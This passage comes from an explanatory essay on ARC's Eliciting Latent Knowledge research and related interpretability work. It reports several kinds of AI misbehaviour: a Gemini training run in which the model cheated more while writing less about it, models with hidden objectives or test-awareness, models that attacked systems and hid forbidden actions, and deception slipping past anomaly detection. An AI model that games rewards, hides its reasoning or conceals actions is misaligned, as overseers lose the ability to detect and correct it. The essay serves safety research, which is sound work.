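The descriptions can also be wrong. For example, they may mention a particular king when the text refers only to his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check important conclusions by other means.

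They also gave the tool to AI agents auditing a model with a hidden objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into it. Agents with the tool found the root cause more effectively than agents without it, and could do so without seeing the training data. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved another tool, which reads out single concepts from a model's intermediate layers. The new version is better at revealing the unstated steps in a model's reasoning.

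Large laboratories have moved towards this sort of work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith described how a Google DeepMind team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 for problems on which it could measure progress by experiment. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors on its models based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

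### A penalty that taught silence

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a real case of a model learning exactly what its training rewarded. Cheng (2026) drew attention to the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

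If the 26% increase applied to the number of cheating solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't discuss openly would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did discuss openly would have fallen from 89 to 80.

The model could have satisfied a penalty on its reasoning by cheating less or by writing less about cheating, and somebody who read only the reasoning would have seen the same improvement either way. The direct translator and the human simulator pose the same problem. Here training produced the unwanted solution, and the model wrote less about cheating. In a similar run, after Google had removed the reasoning from the penalty's input, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google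 doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This wasn't a test of ELK, because nobody was training the model to answer questions about what it knew. Google could also recognise the silent cheating by looking at the solutions, but in the case that worries ARC, the evidence people could inspect would look fine too.

### What a test costs and what a failure rules out

Ideas on paper cost ARC's contest roughly $1,400 in awards per proposal, and Cotra estimated that each would take a newcomer about 20 hours. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, tested a single idea on six models and ten datasets with about nine prompts per dataset, or about 540 combinations.

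The difference in effort narrows once somebody has built a good test. Cywiński and colleagues tried about eight techniques on the same three kinds of model, then released the models and code so that others could add more. ARC's list of counterexamples saved work in much the same way. Ideas that take little work to propose can also take a lot of work to judge well, as ARC found in its contest.

A counterexample on paper can rule out a whole family of strategies at once. The hidden code ruled out every simple version of the reporter that helps another AI, whatever its architecture or training data, but only as a worst-case solution. A strategy that fails in the worst case can still be useful, and this design is behind one of Anthropic's auditing tools. ARC itself expected a practical attempt at ELK to use several strategies that fail in the worst case.

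An experiment can show that a method fails in a real model, as the banana experiment did for CCS, but a new method might pass the same test. The theorem, not the experiment, showed that the fault lay in the CCS loss itself rather than in one model or prompt. Experimental success is harder to interpret than failure. The results of Burns and colleagues were real, but a year later it was clear that they didn't show what they had seemed to.

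### How disputes end and which failures appear in print

Christiano and colleagues wrote that until somebody solves ELK and can define it formally, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". When a builder disputed a counterexample, as the entrant who ran the reporter backwards did, the two sides could only refine their stories.

Experiments can settle more disputes than counterexamples on paper can. Anyone who doubts the effect of "Banana" and "Shed" can add the words and train the probe again, and Cywiński and colleagues found their own error by changing the training data. But when the dispute is about what a model believes, experimenters also lack known correct answers to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether their tool could detect that a model suspected it was being tested. They couldn't check this directly, so they compared how often signs of suspicion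 appeared in different settings. The signs were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence, but deciding how much it proves still takes judgment.

ARC's game is designed to make failures publishable. The 2021 report consists largely of strategies that its own writers had broken, and the contest results explain what was wrong with most of the entries. Experimenters have no such rule, and a probe that never worked may go unpublished. Still, their record of reporting failures is better than one might fear. Farquhar and colleagues published a paper about another team's failure, Google disclosed an embarrassing training run, and the DeepMind interpretability team published negative results on one of its main tools. However, the correction to the secret-word results is in a footnote.

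### Relevance to stronger models

ARC's claim that models were too weak for the important experiments was more convincing in 2021 than it is now. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers now have real examples of models that know more than they write. ARC's worry about timing looks better founded, because the experiments have become possible just as Anthropic says it needs their results.

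Experiments can also miss an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. A breaker can ask about such an ability before any model has it.

The largest gap concerns ontology mismatch, which ARC's hardest counterexamples assume. The hidden fact in each of these experiments is a word, a gender, an instruction, or whether a review is positive. People have concepts for all of these, and the researchers need to know the answer to score the method. ELK is hardest when nobody can supply the answer and the model's concepts may not match any person's.

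Cywiński and colleagues came closest to this by using a weak auditor. The model with the coded instruction could read Base64 and the smaller auditor couldn't, so the auditor stood in for a person facing a more knowledgeable AI, while the researchers still had the answer. But the auditor lacked only the skill of decoding, and could understand the whole instruction once somebody decoded it.

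## ARC's move from informal counterexamples to formal conjectures

When Christiano and colleagues posed ELK in December 2021, they expected that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving it or understand much better what made it difficult. Christiano thought there was about an even chance that a worst-case solution existed, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change how ARC saw the problem.

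ARC had hoped the game would end with either a strategy that survived on paper or a test case that persuaded it ELK was impossible, but the year produced neither. ARC did learn more about why simple strategies fail, so the first forecast was partly right. The 25% forecast is harder to score. ARC's picture did change, because it turned from training reporters to a mathematical problem about explanations. But that change is major progress only if the new approach works, and ARC still doesn't know whether it does. The question behind the 50% figure is also still open.

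### From reasons to heuristic arguments

The new approach developed from an appendix to the 2021 report, which proposed examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The crudest explanation is "just because", where someone runs the whole computation on many inputs and sees that the answers agree. A better explanation would be a short argument from the model's structure.

Christiano and colleagues also sketched a way to use a reason as evidence that a reporter is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reporter in a million is honest, and that a certain reason is a billion times more likely to be found for an honest reporter than for a random one. Finding that reason makes the odds about 1,000 to 1 that the reporter is honest. For this test, ARC needed rules for arguments that are weaker than proofs but more informative than a series of examples.

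It took up this problem in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described as "currently central" to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Take three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. Let *X* be the event that *a* and *b* are both 1, and *Y* the event that *a* and *c* are both 1. Each has probability 1/4, so the first estimate for both happening is

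1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

Then someone notices that *X* and *Y* share the bit *a*. Both happen only if all three bits are 1, so the estimate rises to 1/8. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can always be overturned by a better one.

### Detecting an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applied this to the diamond example. Suppose that two cameras watch the pedestal and each shows a diamond in 90% of the predicted videos (the numbers are again invented). If the cameras were independent, they would agree 82% of the time. Suppose they instead agree 99.9% of the time. The extra agreement needs an explanation, which is usually that both cameras are filming the same diamond. A thief who feeds both cameras the same forged picture also makes them agree, but for a different reason.

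This suggests a method that needs no reporter:

1. The developer collects ordinary plans and the videos that the predictor forecasts for them.
2. An algorithm finds an explanation for the regularities in those forecasts, such as the agreement between cameras.
3. When the AI suggests a new plan, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation accounts for the new forecast.
4. If it doesn't, the developer rejects the plan, even if nobody can say what is wrong with it.

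People never have to understand the explanation, so nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. This avoids the severe ontology mismatch that ARC's hardest counterexamples depended on. Filan (2023), who interviewed ARC's Mark Xu about the method, described the hope that formal rules for heuristic arguments would let researchers define such an anomaly mathematically.

A breaker can still object that an unusual reason may be harmless, in which case the developer rejects good plans. Worse, the explanation from step 2 might already include a general tendency of the AI to work out what its overseers can see. A later deception would then follow from the usual explanation and not be flagged.

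### The no-coincidence conjecture

Anomaly detection assumes that the regularities in a model's behaviour have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has stated a similar belief about mathematics, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits whose every step can run backwards. The circuit takes 3*n* bits and outputs 3*n* bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of the right kind. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing such an output, so the chance that none does is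 about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

This probability is about 1% for *n* = 2 and about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ for *n* = 10. Some circuits still have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists which reads a circuit and a piece of advice, and which meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept.
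- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice is evidence that may fall short of proof. If a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest, the independence estimate gives it about a 37% chance of having property P. The program has to accept all such circuits that have the property, so it will probably accept many that don't.

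If the second condition covered every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, a "no" answer does too. ARC also thinks NP ≠ coNP, but believes that the 1% exception makes checking far easier. For example, the program may accept any circuit with a strange mixture of gates without further checks, because random circuits seldom have one.

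### What a counterexample now has to do

ARC reached this statement by breaking earlier ones. In the first version, the circuit had a single output bit and the coincidence was that it always output 1. A program could "explain" this without any advice by trying a few random inputs. Many random circuits also have a constant output, so the coincidence wasn't surprising. A second version gave the circuits more output bits, so trying random inputs no longer worked, but the coincidence still wasn't surprising. The third version used reversible circuits.

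ARC had started with an even simpler problem, described in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. ARC looked at random networks of points in three equal groups and asked when the number of triangles is outrageously high. With 10,000 points in each group, a typical network in this setting has around a million triangles, give or take a thousand, and ten million would count as outrageous. ARC has a proof that short advice can always explain such an excess, but it considered the result uninteresting because triangles allow too few kinds of structure.

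These defeats were quick and clear because nobody has to judge whether a program could plausibly try a few inputs. ARC conceded in the same way when a reader found a two-by-two counterexample to its 2023 matrix completion question.

Refuting the current conjecture is much harder than breaking an ELK proposal. In the builder-breaker game, the builder committed to a strategy, and one plausible failure defeated it. The conjecture is that *some* checking program works, so the breaker must show that every possible program fails. Finding a circuit that no known program can explain would not be enough, because a program can include a list of exceptions.

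If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, provided that random circuits almost never have property P. An outright refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore the more famous claim that P ≠ NP. A breaker is more likely to offer a refutation that rests on another unproved assumption.

The builder's task is no easier. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. It thinks finding a particular program that probably works is more realistic. The breaker could then attack that program by supplying advice that makes it accept more than 1% of random circuits, which anyone could check by running the program.

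No person or AI system appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. An ARC researcher says in the same comments that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a weak version implies arbitrarily stronger ones, so refuting a strong version would also count against the weak one.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) suggest moving the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. They prove that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not meet this condition because it averages about 0.4, but subtracting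 that average fixes the problem. Neural networks are closer to ARC's purpose than circuits are, though the paper does not settle the conjecture.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The task is to estimate a network's average output. The usual way is to run it on random inputs, which is the "just because" reason of 2021. ARC believes that an algorithm with a good explanation of the network can always do at least as well in the same time. If there is time for 1/ε² runs, the requirement is

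squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output.

With ε = 0.1, the algorithm gets the time of 100 runs, and its squared error may be at most 1% of the variance.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and 100 tests all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until someone explains why the tests gave 1. An AI that has learned to behave well whenever people can check it would also pass 100 tests, which is a reason to accept this seemingly perverse estimate.

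*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ is assigned +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If the signs are equally common and unrelated, their average should be close to zero. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, implies that the total of the first *N* signs grows hardly faster than √*N*, as it would for coin tosses. For 2³⁰ numbers, that suggests an average of around 0.00003. Guessing zero without checking any numbers would therefore be far more accurate than averaging 10,000 random samples, which has a typical error of 0.01.

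ARC's first statement of the principle was flawed because it allowed the explanation to simply state the answer. In the revised version, the explanation has to help with questions drawn at random from a large set, so there is no single answer to state. The principle is still only partly precise because "mechanistic" has no formal definition.

ARC has made progress but is still some way from solving ELK. By late 2025 it had an algorithm for estimating how much space a set of random boundaries encloses. For networks with random weights, it had an algorithm that tracks averages, variances and more complex correlations from layer to layer, along with experiments and a proof sketch. But a random network has learned nothing, and the explanation in these problems is empty. For trained networks, ARC reported only partial progress, on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer.

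### Objections to the agenda

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, the second post in his series, notes that it is always somewhat unclear when one has explained a model's behaviour well enough. This is why ARC wants explanations to perform definite tasks, such as catching anomalies and estimating the chance of rare outputs. ARC recommends the series in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who want to understand the objections.

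One difficulty is that a model's success depends partly on facts about the world. For example, nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask for help with homework. If ARC failed to explain something, it could always blame the data. According to a reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, purely computational systems offer a clean subproblem in which this excuse isn't available. ARC's recent work on random networks is an example.

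The Alignment Research Center overview acknowledges a second gap, which is that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to turn a network's structure into useful advice. The writer says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he divides the agenda into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its labour obsolete. If the agenda is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This forecast is more useful than those of 2021 because ARC can compare its algorithms with sampling.

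### Whether ARC abandoned the game

ARC's statements support the view that the first formal problems came directly from the builder-breaker game. ARC presented the post on anomaly detection as a follow-up to the ELK report, and the presumption of independence as part of its approach to ELK. The idea of examining reasons was in print before the contest opened, so it didn't come from the contest entries.

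ARC formulated the no-coincidence conjecture in 2023 and later said it hadn't worked on it directly for a while, although its belief in the agenda partly depends on the conjecture. Anomaly detection, the step that connects explanations to the diamond, is mostly on hold. According to the Alignment Research Center overview, nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and the writer doubts that anyone at ARC can explain in detail how it would work. Christiano says he hasn't developed it much recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. ARC now hopes mainly to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model to lower that estimate, a plan that doesn't include a reporter to answer questions.

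ARC still proposes general claims and tries to break them, and some old counterexamples still constrain its work. During the contest, ARC used a cryptographic method of scrambling programs as its extreme example of a disguised human simulator. Because of the same method, ARC now expects that nobody could always explain a finished network from its weights alone. It therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the network's structure forms. ARC has relaxed one demand, however. It once wanted a solution to ELK to add only slightly to the cost of training, but it now says that doubling that cost would be well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

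### ELK as a causal diagram

While ARC worked on explanations, Friedl and colleagues formally defined ELK in June 2026. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and for the utilities that training rewards.

In their example, an AI reads a weather report containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions. Sunshine affects these measurements but is latent for the developers, meaning they can't observe it, so the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward. A training strategy consists of a reward based only on what the developers observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm. The strategy solves ELK if it produces an agent that answers questions honestly, including questions about sunshine, and performs optimally under every change of circumstance.

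The definitions separate honesty from truth. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest mistake, as will one who wrongly believes that perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers then rewards honesty, as long as whoever gives the reward knows the truth.

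An evaluator's mistakes can reward dishonest answers, and the paper distinguishes systematic mistakes from random ones, a distinction mostly missing from ARC's game. Suppose it rains on 80% of days when the gauge shows a trace of water, but the evaluator always labels those days dry. An agent can learn this pattern and earn more reward by answering "dry", which it believes to be false. If the evaluator instead gets a random 10% of labels wrong, the honest answer still earns a reward 90% of the time and remains the best policy.

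The main theorem concerns an evaluator who errs only outside training. Its short proof compares a reward for the true answer with a reward for the evaluator's answer. Both rewards favour the same behaviour throughout training, so an algorithm with no preference between capable agents may produce an agent that pursues either reward. The abstract sounds broader than the theorem because it rules out a guarantee from any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, without mentioning the condition that the algorithm has no preference between capable agents.

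This confirms ARC's first counterexample, the human simulator. The theorem also extends it to evaluators that aren't human and states the conditions under which the bad agent is possible. It doesn't overturn any of the informal counterexamples, but it doesn't address most of them either. ARC's later rounds concerned penalties that would break the tie between the two reporters, and a predictor whose concepts don't match human ones. Friedl and colleagues set the mismatch aside and propose no penalties.

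The definition of honesty may also be too weak for the vault. It treats the answer the agent considers most probable as the honest one, so an agent that puts the chance of theft at 40% is honest when it answers that the diamond is safe, even though a developer would want to know about the 40%. A harder problem, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work, is what counts as an honest answer when the question is about something that the agent's model of the world doesn't contain.
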